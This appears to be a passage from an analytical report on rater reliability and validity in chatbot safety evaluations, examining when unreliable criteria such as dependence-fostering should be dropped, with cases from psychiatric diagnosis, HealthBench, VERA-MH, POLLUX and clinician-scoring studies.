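The total has a variance of 2, of which real differences contribute 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so its reliability is 1.2 / 2, or 0.60. Its correlation with true safety is (√0.9 + √0.3) / 2, or 0.75. If the evaluator drops the dependence criterion, reliability rises to 0.90, but the correlation with true safety falls to √0.9 / √2, or 0.67. An evaluator who required a reliability of at least 0.70 would therefore accept only the evaluation without the dependence criterion, even though it measures true safety less accurately.

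Suppose instead that the two behaviours have a true correlation of 0.9, so that chatbots which handle crises well nearly always avoid fostering dependence. Dropping the dependence criterion then raises the score's correlation with true safety from 0.85 to 0.92, because the crisis score already contains most of the information about dependence and the dependence score mainly adds error.

| Relation between the behaviours | Criteria scored | Reliability of the total | Correlation with true safety | Pairs of chatbots ranked correctly |
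|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Both | 0.60 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Unrelated | Crisis handling only | 0.90 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Correlated at 0.9 | Both | 0.73 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Correlated at 0.9 | Crisis handling only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 88% |

Dropping a criterion is therefore harmless, or even helpful, when other criteria cover the same behaviour, but harmful when none do. With these reliabilities, keeping and dropping the criterion are equally good when the true correlation between the behaviours is about 0.47.

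When the two behaviours are unrelated, dropping the dependence criterion reduces the share of correctly ranked pairs only from 77% to 73%. All of that loss is in measuring how well chatbots avoid dependence, with which the total's correlation falls from 0.39 to 0. Better raters cannot make up for the missing criterion, because even a perfectly reliable score for crisis handling would correlate with safety at only 0.71. If the evaluator kept the dependence criterion and improved its reliability from 0.3 to 0.6, the total's correlation with safety would rise to 0.86.

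The rule stops holding if the reliability of the dependence score is below about 0.15. Adding the score at full weight would then make the total worse, even when the behaviours are unrelated. The evaluator would be right to leave it out of the total, but would then have no evidence about dependence.

Instead of weighting the criteria equally, an evaluator who knew their reliabilities and the correlation between them could give the noisier score less weight. With ideal weights, an extra criterion never makes the total worse. In the unrelated case, giving dependence 58% of the weight of crisis handling raises the correlation with safety from 0.75 to 0.77. In the correlated case, giving it 15% produces a correlation of 0.93, slightly better than dropping it. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the reliabilities and the correlation between criteria, often from a small pilot study, so the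 ideal weights are uncertain.

Attenuation makes it harder to estimate whether a criterion is redundant. Because both scores contain error, behaviours with a true correlation of 0.47 would produce scores that correlate at only about 0.24. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here √(0.9 × 0.3), or 0.52.

Johnson, in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, warns that this correction can overshoot. When two forms of a test are not equivalent, the estimated reliability falls but the observed correlation does not, so the corrected correlation is too high. Something similar could happen if two raters use slightly different versions of a criterion. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30 and the estimated reliability for dependence is 0.3. The corrected correlation is then 0.58, and the criterion looks redundant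 enough to drop. If the differing versions had lowered the estimate from a true reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation should be 0.41.

### When the disagreement is systematic

All of these calculations assume random error, which averages out as evaluators add raters, but systematic disagreement does not average out. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of model judges, follows earlier measurement theorists in treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Disagreement between two camps of raters is a problem of both reliability and validity.

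Suppose each clinician scores dependence without random error, but by one of two standards. Some clinicians reward warmth towards an isolated user, and others reward replies that point the user towards other people. If scores under the two standards correlate at 0.3 across chatbots, two clinicians who use different standards will have an inter-rater correlation of 0.3, the same as in the random-error case. Crisis handling is unrelated to either standard and still has a reliability of 0.9.

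If the evaluation is meant to apply the first camp's standard, a total that uses a first-camp clinician's dependence score correlates with true safety at 0.97, while one that uses a second-camp clinician's score correlates at 0.62. Dropping dependence altogether would give a higher correlation, 0.67, even though the second-camp clinician made no mistakes by her own standard.

Averaging the ratings of equal numbers of clinicians from both camps gives 0.88, and recruiting more clinicians in the same proportions doesn't change that. If the error were random, more raters would have moved the figure towards 0.97. If the evaluators decide that safety means an even balance of the two standards, the same average gives 0.97. So they have to decide what the criterion is meant to measure before they can work out whether keeping it helps.

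Clinicians who share a systematic error, such as marking down chatbots that use slang, still agree with one another. The error adds construct-irrelevant variance, which Messick specifies is reliable variance, so it raises the coefficient of agreement.

### Moss's challenge and the replies

The attenuation argument assumes that validity requires some reliability. Educational researcher Pamela Moss questioned this in her 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* Testers normally establish reliability by having raters score the same work independently and comparing their scores. Moss argued that this is only one way to justify a conclusion, and that insisting on it favours standardised tasks over richer evidence.

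Her alternative came from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Readers who know the context study all the evidence about a person together, test their reading of each part against the whole, and debate until they reach a conclusion they can defend. University hiring committees work in roughly this way. Their members read the files and argue about the candidates, without trying to produce independent scores that match. On this view, an initial disagreement is a reason to look at the evidence again.

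Replying to Moss in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, Mislevy (1994) agrees if "reliability" means only particular coefficients, such as correlations between raters, because these suit only some problems. He disagrees if it means the credibility of the evidence for a conclusion. He argues that someone who accepts weak evidence uncritically may reach a correct conclusion, but not a valid one. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also blames inconsistent definitions of reliability for unnecessary controversy in the field, and proposes a single conceptual definition that does not depend on any statistical model.

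Mislevy's distinction is useful for the dependence criterion. A panel of clinicians could read several months of one user's conversations, argue about them, and write a reasoned finding that the chatbot made the user more isolated. Disagreement between their first impressions would not refute that finding. But the finding is not credible if a second panel with the same evidence would probably reach the opposite conclusion. Only a second panel or some other independent check could reveal this.

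Moss's approach also works better for a few cases than for thousands. An evaluation that ranks 20 chatbots on 1,000 transcripts each needs scores that mean the same thing regardless of who assigned them, and no panel can debate all 20,000 transcripts. Her argument therefore supports keeping dependence in an evaluation as a matter for judgment, but it does little to justify adding an unreliable number to a safety score.

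### Reliability and content validity in rubric research

Chehbouni and colleagues observe that research on model judges has focused more on whether their scores are consistent than on whether they are valid. They list *content validity*, which corresponds closely to coverage, as one part of validity.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways in which a rubric can fail. It classes three as failures of reliability: subjective wording, requirements without a clear basis for checking them, and criteria that combine several requirements. It classes the other six, including missing criteria, as failures of content validity. By this scheme, an evaluator who deletes a vaguely worded dependence criterion removes a reliability failure but introduces a content validity failure.

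The team tested whether statistics could detect such failures. They took 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and programming tasks, damaged them in known ways, and compared each damaged version with its original. One of their measures was Lawshe's content validity ratio, which comes from a panel's votes on whether a criterion is essential:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

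N is the number of panel members and n is the number who vote "essential". If four of five members do so, the ratio is 0.6. The team averaged the ratio over all the criteria in a rubric.

That average held up when the team deleted half of a rubric's criteria, as expected, since the panel votes only on the criteria that remain. An evaluator can find every remaining criterion essential without learning what is missing. Finding omissions requires comparing the rubric with a separate list of what it should cover, and Aich and colleagues include a measure of this type.

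The study has an important weakness here because its panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model. The results show how the statistics respond to deliberate damage, but not whether human experts would vote the same way. Also, none of the rubrics assessed how a chatbot treats vulnerable users.

Its results on weighting are still relevant. In the original rubrics, a reply could fail the lowest-weighted criterion that the simulated panel considered essential and keep 95% of the available score, on average. A criterion can therefore remain in a rubric and barely affect the result. Messick raises a related concern that totals let good performance on one skill compensate for poor performance on another, and mentions minimum requirements for each skill as an alternative. A minimum requirement for dependence would prevent a good crisis score from hiding a failure there, but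 it would also make the pass or fail decision depend on the least reliable score in the rubric.

### What developers have reason to improve

Developers respond to evaluations, so dropping a criterion may also change the chatbots, which the analysis so far has treated as fixed. Once the criterion is dropped, the published score gives developers no reason to improve the behaviour that criterion covered, though they may have other reasons, such as lawsuits, bad publicity or their own standards.

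Ennis made this argument about American schools, where states had introduced tests to hold schools accountable and principals were urging teachers to raise scores. He warned that schools would be rewarded for the wrong things and pressed to neglect important ones. He also thought the word "reliability" added to the problem, because parents and politicians take it to mean "trustworthy". Consistency figures often exceed 0.9, while correlations with readily available evidence of validity are often between 0.2 and 0.4, so test makers have a motive to emphasise consistency. He relied mostly on his own experience, including work with a national testing organisation, and did not measure how schools responded.

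Even a noisy criterion gives developers some incentive to improve the behaviour it measures, and dropping the criterion removes that incentive. In the two-behaviour example, a developer who improves crisis handling by one standard deviation can expect the standardised crisis score to rise by 0.95. The same improvement in avoiding dependence would raise the standardised dependence score by 0.55 on average, which is a little over half as much and less predictable in any single evaluation.

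The incentive becomes more direct when developers use a rubric for training, as Aich and colleagues note they now do. Training a model to score highly on the rubric puts no pressure on it to avoid a behaviour that the rubric omits. Aich and colleagues propose comparing models trained on intact and damaged rubrics but have not yet done so.

Developers can also make an omitted behaviour worse without intending to. Suppose the candidate versions that handle crises best tend to foster more dependence, perhaps because users confide in a chatbot they feel attached to. If crisis handling and avoiding dependence correlate at −0.5, a version that scores two standard deviations above average on crisis handling will on average be almost one standard deviation below average at avoiding dependence. An evaluation that scores only crisis handling would favour that version.

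A reasonable objection to using an unreliable criterion as an incentive is that developers may raise their scores without improving the behaviour. If clinicians' scores for dependence partly reflect tone or length, a developer may find it easier to change those than to reduce dependence. Developers cannot exploit random error in this way, because it follows no pattern, but they can exploit systematic error. A criterion may therefore reward the wrong change if raters share a bias, or if the developer knows which camp of raters will do the scoring.

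Incentives also weaken the rule about redundant criteria. Two behaviours may correlate at 0.9 among today's chatbots because developers who take care over one also take care over the other. If only one of them is scored, such as crisis handling, a developer can improve it alone, for instance by inserting a telephone number automatically, and the correlation may disappear. An evaluator who drops a criterion as redundant would need to score it again on later chatbots to check that it still is.

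## Cases in which unreliable criteria were dropped, narrowed or kept

Psychiatrists had to decide what to do with unreliable criteria long before AI evaluators did, and researchers have studied the consequences of those decisions for more than forty years. The AI cases are newer and less complete. In most of them, the designers either narrowed a criterion to specific actions or kept it and changed how they used the scores.

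### Antisocial personality disorder

Before 1980, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, defined antisocial personality mostly by character traits. The 1968 edition described people who were selfish, callous, impulsive and unable to feel guilt. A history of repeated offences was not enough for the diagnosis, so psychiatrists had to distinguish people who lacked normal feeling for others from ordinary criminals.

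Callousness is difficult to score because a clinician has to infer it, often from an interview with someone who has good reasons to lie. DSM-II gave no rule about how much evidence was enough. In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reviewed earlier studies and found poor agreement among psychiatrists on most diagnostic categories. Spitzer then led the work on the third edition, DSM-III, and made reliability one of its main aims.

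The new definition of antisocial personality disorder drew heavily on the work of Lee Robins, a sociologist who had followed more than 500 patients of a St. Louis child guidance clinic into adulthood. She doubted that clinicians could judge traits such as guilt consistently, and expected them to agree more easily about what a person had done. She also had evidence that conduct was informative, since nearly all adults with the disorder had shown serious behaviour problems as children, although most children with such problems did not develop it.

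DSM-III (1980) replaced the character traits with lists of behaviours. A diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder required at least three of 12 behaviours before the age of 15, such as truancy or theft, and at least four of nine since turning 18, such as failing to keep a job or repeatedly getting into fights, along with some further conditions. Callousness was no longer a criterion. When Graham Mellsop and colleagues tested DSM-III's personality disorders in 1982, antisocial personality disorder had the highest kappa, 0.49, while schizoid personality disorder was close to 0. Counting behaviours seems to have helped, although 0.49 is still modest.

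The psychologist Robert Hare objected that the new category included many persistent offenders who could feel remorse and form attachments, and excluded callous, manipulative people who had stayed out of trouble or had no record of misconduct in childhood. He thought the diagnosis should have captured psychopathy, and he reported that antisocial personality disorder was two to three times as common as psychopathy among prisoners. In Messick's terms, the criteria underrepresented callousness and also counted criminality that had other causes.

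Hare's argument depends on what the diagnosis was meant to identify. He measured psychopathy with a checklist that he had designed and from which he earned royalties, so his figures show that the two methods select different people but not which method is right. Robins could reply that she wanted a category that described the course of a person's life, and that her criteria provided one. But a clinician who needed to know whether someone was callous could no longer learn that from the diagnosis. The manual's 1987 revision partly met this objection by adding lack of remorse to the adult criteria, though a person could still qualify without it.

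Defining a disorder by listed symptoms doesn't guarantee that clinicians will agree on the diagnosis. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the DSM-5 field trials, in which reliability across 23 diagnoses ranged from very good to unacceptable. Major depression had a kappa of 0.28 despite its structured criteria. The American Psychiatric Association kept the diagnosis anyway, and it is hard to imagine a useful manual of mental disorders without it.

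### The Psychopathy Checklist

Hare thought raters could score callousness with better instructions and better evidence. He published the Psychopathy Checklist in 1980 and a revised version in 1991. The revised checklist has written descriptions of 20 items, including callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the files on their history, and scores each item 0, 1 or 2. North American researchers usually treat a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy.

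In research studies, trained raters commonly reach an intraclass correlation above 0.80 for the total score. This is good evidence that the assessment could have kept the traits and still been reliable. It is weaker evidence that raters can score callousness reliably, because the total also includes items about conduct, such as juvenile delinquency, and can be reliable even if some of its items are not.

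Agreement was much worse in court. In 2008 Daniel Murrie and colleagues examined one American state's trials on whether to confine sex offenders after their prison sentences. In 23 cases, experts for opposing sides had scored the same person. The intraclass correlation for a single expert's total was 0.39, and the opposing experts' scores usually differed in the direction that favoured the side that had hired them. Another study of sex offenders, by John Edens and colleagues, found weaker agreement on the personality items than on the behavioural ones.

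Those trials don't show that payment changed anyone's scores, because lawyers may have chosen experts whose views suited them. In an experiment published in 2013, Murrie's team paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Lawyers' choices could not explain this difference, because the researchers had assigned the sides.

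An instrument can be reliable when a research group uses it and unreliable when people with opposing interests do. Agreement among an AI developer's own staff on how to score a criterion does not show that a regulator's staff, or a claimant's expert witness, would give the same scores. Disagreement is most likely on criteria that leave the most to judgment.

### HealthBench

*HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria for judging the chatbot's final reply. The project involved 262 physicians and produced 48,562 distinct criteria. Most apply to only one conversation, such as a criterion that the reply should mention a particular drug interaction. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and each one it meets adds or subtracts up to 10 points.

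A criterion written for one conversation may reflect one physician's preferences. OpenAI therefore also defined 34 *consensus criteria* for behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as sending a user to emergency care or asking for missing information. A separate version of the benchmark, with 3,671 conversations, uses only these criteria.

"Consensus" here means the physicians had to agree that a criterion suited a conversation, not that a reply met it. For example, if a user describes crushing chest pain, several physicians can agree that this is an emergency and that the reply should send the user to hospital, but still disagree about whether "please see a doctor soon" was good enough.

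OpenAI separately collected physicians' judgments of whether replies met the consensus criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians made 60,896 of these decisions, usually with two physicians for each, and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The 34 criteria have only 30 distinct wordings. Those with identical wording presumably apply to different kinds of conversation.

HealthBench's method, which selects criteria by whether clinicians agree that they apply, would probably have kept the dependence criterion for the support chatbot. Clinicians might all agree that the criterion matters when a lonely user says the chatbot is her only friend, but split evenly over whether the reply fostered dependence. Selecting criteria by agreement on the scores would remove this one. Agreement about applicability is the better test of whether a behaviour belongs in the evaluation, but it doesn't show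 whether anyone can score the behaviour consistently.

OpenAI kept criteria on which physicians disagreed and used the level of disagreement as a standard for the model judge, GPT-4.1. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were correct with the share of true cases it found, was 0.709 out of 1. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether the judge can stand in for another physician, but it gives no reason to trust either the judge or a physician on a reply about which physicians disagree.

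The consensus version omits 1,329 of the 5,000 conversations and any concern that physicians did not agree was relevant. A hazard that only one specialist recognised could appear in the full benchmark but not in the consensus version. OpenAI published both, so other researchers can compare them to see what the consensus requirement excluded.

### VERA-MH

Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed VERA-MH, began with five broad criteria for conversations about suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (October 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave matching ratings 43% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 36%, on whether the chatbot "takes appropriate actions".

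The team blamed brief training and unclear differences between the ratings. It reduced the ratings from five to four by merging "neutral" with "missed opportunity". However, the 57% figure was calculated with those two ratings already treated as equal, so merging them could not have reduced that disagreement. The changes to the criteria and to how raters applied them were more important.

By early 2026 the team had renamed all five criteria and made several of them more specific. The table compares the short descriptions in the concept paper with those in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the later validation study.

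| October 2025 | 2026 | Main change in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Detects risk | Detects Potential Risk | Also counts false alarms |
| Probes risk | Confirms Risk | Requires at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts |
| Takes appropriate actions | Guides to Human Care | Lists the actions, such as giving specific crisis resources and addressing barriers to seeking help |
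| Validates and collaborates | Supportive Conversation | Also covers validation that reinforces suicidal thinking |
| Maintains safe boundaries | Follows AI Boundaries | Adds reminders of the chatbot's limits and a ban on encouraging reliance on AI over human help |

The "appropriate actions" criterion changed the most. In the earlier version, clinicians decided which next steps suited the user's level of risk, with crisis resources and referral to a human provider as examples. The later version breaks this judgment into separate questions about whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis resource available at all hours, encouraged the user to contact someone they trust, and, if the danger was immediate, urged the user to stay with another person.

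"Probes risk" also became easier to score, but it more clearly lost something in the process. Raters can find one direct question about suicidal thoughts almost as easily as a telephone number. It is harder to judge how well the chatbot followed up on the answer, and the description of best practice doesn't require it to follow up. "Supportive Conversation", by contrast, still depends on judgments of tone, such as whether the chatbot sounds robotic or validates too much.

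The clinicians in the validation study used a form with 30 items, each with its own guidance. Belli and colleagues describe a later version with up to 35 questions. The team seems to have improved consistency by narrowing each question rather than by shortening the rubric. The papers describe this narrowing only in general terms, but the team publishes dated versions of the rubric with its code, so outsiders can trace the changes in wording.

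Belli and colleagues credit the narrower questions and their fixed order with helping to raise agreement. Neither change can explain the whole increase, because the clinicians in the validation study also had more training, practised together beforehand, and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. The chatbots and simulated users were different too. All six raters worked for Spring Health, which the study acknowledges may have raised their agreement. Even after these changes, raters disagreed most on the renamed "Guides to Human Care" criterion, with 34% disagreement.

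The new ratings also changed what counts as a serious failure. In the first version, the worst rating, "actively damaging", was for replies that were harmful or ignored blatant risk. Its replacement, "high potential for harm", also covers omissions, such as failing to give crisis resources when the user needs them. Clinicians gave the worst rating 7% of the time in the early trial and 24% of the time in the validation study. The conversations had changed as well, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new definition, and comparing the two figures could wrongly suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous.

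A single item can now decide the rating for a whole criterion, because the most serious failure sets the result. If two clinicians agree on everything except whether the chatbot gave a usable crisis resource, one may record best practice and the other high potential for harm. The validation study lists this as a limitation that may weaken the rubric's validity. The rule still has a sound purpose, which is to prevent a warm conversation from making up for a missed emergency.

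The model judge stops at the first failure on each criterion, so some failures go uncounted. If a chatbot gives no crisis resource and also leaves a person in immediate danger alone, the judge may record only the first failure. In the validation study, the judge gave "Guides to Human Care" the worst rating in 21 of 90 conversations because the chatbot had not suggested professional resources and a trusted person. It gave that rating in seven others because the chatbot had not urged a user in immediate danger to be with someone. The second failure could have been more common, since the judge may never have reached that question in some conversations. Belli and colleagues note that an evaluator could ask every question instead, which would cost more but reveal all the failures.

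A larger gap is that the judge marks the remaining criteria "not relevant" and stops if it finds no sign of suicide risk. It would therefore never apply VERA-MH's rule against encouraging reliance on AI to the support chatbot's conversation with a user who is lonely but not suicidal. This follows from the team's decision to evaluate only suicide risk, which it defends as a way to be precise. The result therefore supports claims about how chatbots respond to suicide risk, but broader claims about mental-health safety would need other evidence.

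Even in conversations with suicide risk, the rule produced little evidence about dependence. The validation study's main judge gave the worst rating on "Follows AI Boundaries" for information about suicide methods in two conversations and for a diagnosis in one, but never for encouraging reliance on AI. The chatbots may have behaved well, but each conversation had at most 20 turns, which leaves little time to see someone become dependent.

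### A five-level scale reduced to two

Designers can also keep a detailed scale and base their conclusions on a simpler version of it. Davide and Collovà (2026) did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a study of Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English text. They asked questions with a false premise, such as how many people live in "London, capital of France". In 25 cases where the model repeated a falsehood, they tried to remove its internal representation of the false word and had it answer again.

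Two people then labelled the new answers without knowing whether each came from the intervention or from a control that removed a random direction from the model's internal state. They marked each answer as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, made worse or already correct, so they could record damage that a count of corrections would have missed.

The raters gave the same label to 68% of the answers from the intervention. The paper reports a kappa of 0.54 in most places, though one passage gives 0.45. When the researchers reduced the labels to "corrected" and "not corrected", agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.68. They concluded that the written rules did not separate partial corrections, unchanged answers and damaged answers clearly enough. They based their results on the two labels and reported the finer ones for description only.

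The raters separately counted 13 and 11 answers that the intervention had corrected. After settling their differences, they agreed that it had corrected 11 of 25 and the control none. Their disagreement could not have changed the main claim.

The two-way scale gives much less information about harm, because it puts all 14 answers that the intervention did not correct in one category. The raters had labelled five of these as partly corrected, six as unchanged and three as worse. Davide and Collovà still report the three damaged answers as a drawback of the method. They also warn against using its output as training data without a filter, because some of the new answers would be worse. Three possible cases of damage justify this warning even though the label is unreliable, but they are too few and too uncertain to establish a rate.

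The researchers originally used a language model in place of one of the human raters. On the two-way scale, the model agreed with the human rater more closely (kappa 0.76) than the two humans later agreed with each other (0.68). The researchers replaced the model because it never used the labels "degraded" or "already correct" across 50 answers. With so few answers, the difference in kappa could be chance, but anyone choosing raters by two-way agreement alone would have preferred the model.

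### POLLUX

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) describes POLLUX, a benchmark of Russian text written by language models, which has 66 criteria. The designers merged general criteria that seemed to overlap, but exempted a group they called "subjective" because those were meant to capture a person's overall impression. They kept these criteria even though they expected people's impressions to differ.

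POLLUX only partly adopted the obvious remedy for such differences, which is to assign more raters to the subjective criteria. Three people scored each reply on these criteria, the same number as for general criteria such as language quality. Criteria for major violations had five raters. Specialised criteria, which concern a particular kind of text or task, had only two because the team could not find enough experts.

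Safety was a specialised criterion, so it had two raters. The designers applied it to 30 prompts written to provoke harmful replies, out of 2,100 prompts. A shortage of qualified people therefore affected the criterion for which a missed failure could matter most. More raters would also have been expensive, as the team paid the experts roughly $262,000 for about 24,000 hours of scoring.

In 15,300 cases, or 9.6% of the final dataset, a criterion had two raters who gave different scores, so a majority vote could not settle the disagreement. Martynov and colleagues kept these cases so that every criterion would still be represented, and checked that removing them did not change the ranking of the models. The check supports their decision, but it covers only the overall ranking. The disputed scores could still mislead a developer who wanted to know how one model performed on one specialised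 criterion.

The team averaged the raters' scores on a scale from 0 to 2. If one expert calls a reply inadequate and the other calls it excellent, the average is 1, which the scale defines as acceptable, though neither expert gave it that rating. Publishing both scores would preserve the disagreement but make the table less tidy.

POLLUX used a different rule for major violations and removed a sample if even one rater reported one. The published averages therefore leave out the scores that recorded major violations, so readers need a separate count to know how often the models fail badly. A single report is a sensible trigger for closer inspection rather than removal, because inspection makes a serious problem harder to overlook.

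### What AI developers publish

OpenAI has kept a criterion much like the support chatbot's dependence criterion despite imperfect agreement among raters. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes "emotional reliance" as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

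OpenAI disclosed that its expert clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. This is more informative than a safety score alone, but the raw percentages don't correct for agreement by chance. Kappa, which does, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the replies were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were. OpenAI gave one range for all its sensitive topics, so readers cannot tell whether the clinicians agreed as well about emotional reliance as about suicide.

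Random disagreement between clinicians would not by itself create a 42% difference between two models, especially if the clinicians didn't know which model had written each reply. Systematic disagreement is a bigger concern. If OpenAI trained the newer model to follow one view of good care and chose clinicians who shared it, the improvement would be real by that standard, but clinicians with another view might see a smaller one.

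Anthropic relies more on model judges for this kind of work. Its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include audits in which one model holds simulated conversations with the model under test. A judge then scores the transcripts for behaviours such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. For Bloom, a related tool released in December 2025, Anthropic compared several judges' scores with human labels on 40 transcripts. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the labels.

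A correlation of 0.86 between the judge's scores and the human labels is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how far a second group of people would have agreed with those labels, and it could be just as high if the judge were consistently more lenient than the people. The 40 transcripts are spread over several behaviours, which leaves too few of each to tell which behaviours the judge scores well.

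## Studies in which clinicians scored the safety of chatbot replies

Two studies published in 2026 asked mental-health clinicians to score how safely chatbots respond to distressed users. In one, three psychiatrists agreed so little that a single psychiatrist's score was a poor measure of the reply's safety. In the other, six clinicians agreed well enough for the researchers to use their scores as a reference for model judges. Both studies covered users with suicidal thoughts and used well-known chatbots.

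### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had four language models each answer 90 invented messages from users with mental-health problems. The messages covered conditions from ADHD to psychosis, and varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Three psychiatrists scored all 360 replies on eight criteria, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each reply. They had a written description of every point on every scale, and spent 90 minutes beforehand reviewing the scales and discussing practice scores.

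| Criterion | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average score, psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
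| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of one psychiatrist's score. It is below 0.40 on every criterion, which is poor by a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the range to 0.22–0.56, which is still low for a decision about safety.

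Part of the problem may be that the replies were too similar, which lowers an ICC. The psychiatrists' average scores for severity of harm were between 3.94 and 4.73 out of 5, so they evidently thought most replies were nearly harmless. They could not reliably rank these replies by harm, but they might have done better with a set that included more dangerous ones.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the clinicians disagreed most where mistakes would be most serious. They measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each score and the mean of the three scores for the same reply. It was 0.602 for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD.

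The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). But it compares the lowest of ten categories with one of the highest, and it is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale. The measure also doesn't account for where on the scale the scores fell. If the ADHD replies mostly received 4s and 5s, the psychiatrists had less room to disagree about them.

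### A negative alpha and a strict rater

Alpha can be negative because raters rank replies in opposite orders or because one rater is stricter than the others. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as disagreement worse than chance, and write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, so a difference in strictness could also explain the negative alpha.

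The ICC for the same scores is a good test of these two readings. It is 0.087, with a confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.123. Its numerator, the variance between replies, is estimated from how much pairs of raters' scores rise and fall together, so the ICC would have been negative if the psychiatrists had generally ranked the replies in opposite orders. On average, then, a reply that one psychiatrist scored above their own usual level also got slightly higher scores from the others.

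If the psychiatrists had kept their averages and spreads but assigned their scores at random, alpha would be about −0.3 when based on squared differences, or between about −0.15 and −0.2 when every mismatch counts equally. These are estimates because they rely on a guess about how widely B's scores varied. Either way, a difference in strictness is enough to produce a value close to the published one.

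The paper also reports that, among the replies that A scored as 4, C scored 96% as 2. This adds little, because C also scored 89% of the other replies as 2.

Removing the differences in strictness would not make the criterion reliable. ICC(3,1), which ignores constant differences between raters, is probably between 0.2 and 0.3, based on the published averages and ICC. That is similar to the study's better criteria but still poor. Statistically correcting for C's strictness would also recover little information, because a rater who gives nearly every reply the same score barely distinguishes better replies from worse ones.

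A rater's strictness matters if an evaluation has a pass mark. If a reply needed at least a 4 on boundaries to pass, at least 47% would pass under psychiatrist A, who gave 170 replies a 4 and some others a 5. At most 8% would pass under psychiatrist C, who gave all but 28 replies a 2. A developer's result could therefore depend heavily on which psychiatrist did the scoring, even though the two did not rank the replies in opposite orders.

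### The standards behind the scores

After the scoring, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that each had applied a different clinical standard. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed one that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and that the chatbot has very little information about the user.

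The interviews explain the scores on boundaries particularly well. C gave a high score only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few replies did. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Both views are reasonable, and more practice with the scales would not necessarily have led A and C to agree, since, as B pointed out, there is no objective test for a good response.

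Jafari and colleagues conclude that further discussion could not resolve such differences without making one psychiatrist abandon a defensible position. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems from the interviews, because each standard comes from one person, who explained it after the scoring. None of the psychiatrists scored the replies twice, so nobody knows how consistently they applied their own standards.

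The wording of the boundaries scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", which is close to what C looked for, and A's standard seems looser than the written one. A score of 3 requires a partial disclaimer, and a score of 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Separate questions about whether the chatbot stated its role and whether it offered a diagnosis might have shown that the psychiatrists agreed about what the reply contained and disagreed only about how much it mattered.

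The paper's account of C's standard also conflicts with its printed scales, on which a 5 for either harm criterion means no foreseeable harm. The paper takes C's high scores on these criteria as a sign that C saw more danger than the other two psychiatrists did, which would fit a uniformly strict approach. By the printed definition, C thought the replies were safer than the others did, but also less empathetic and less clear about their limits, which is a coherent opinion but not a uniformly strict one.

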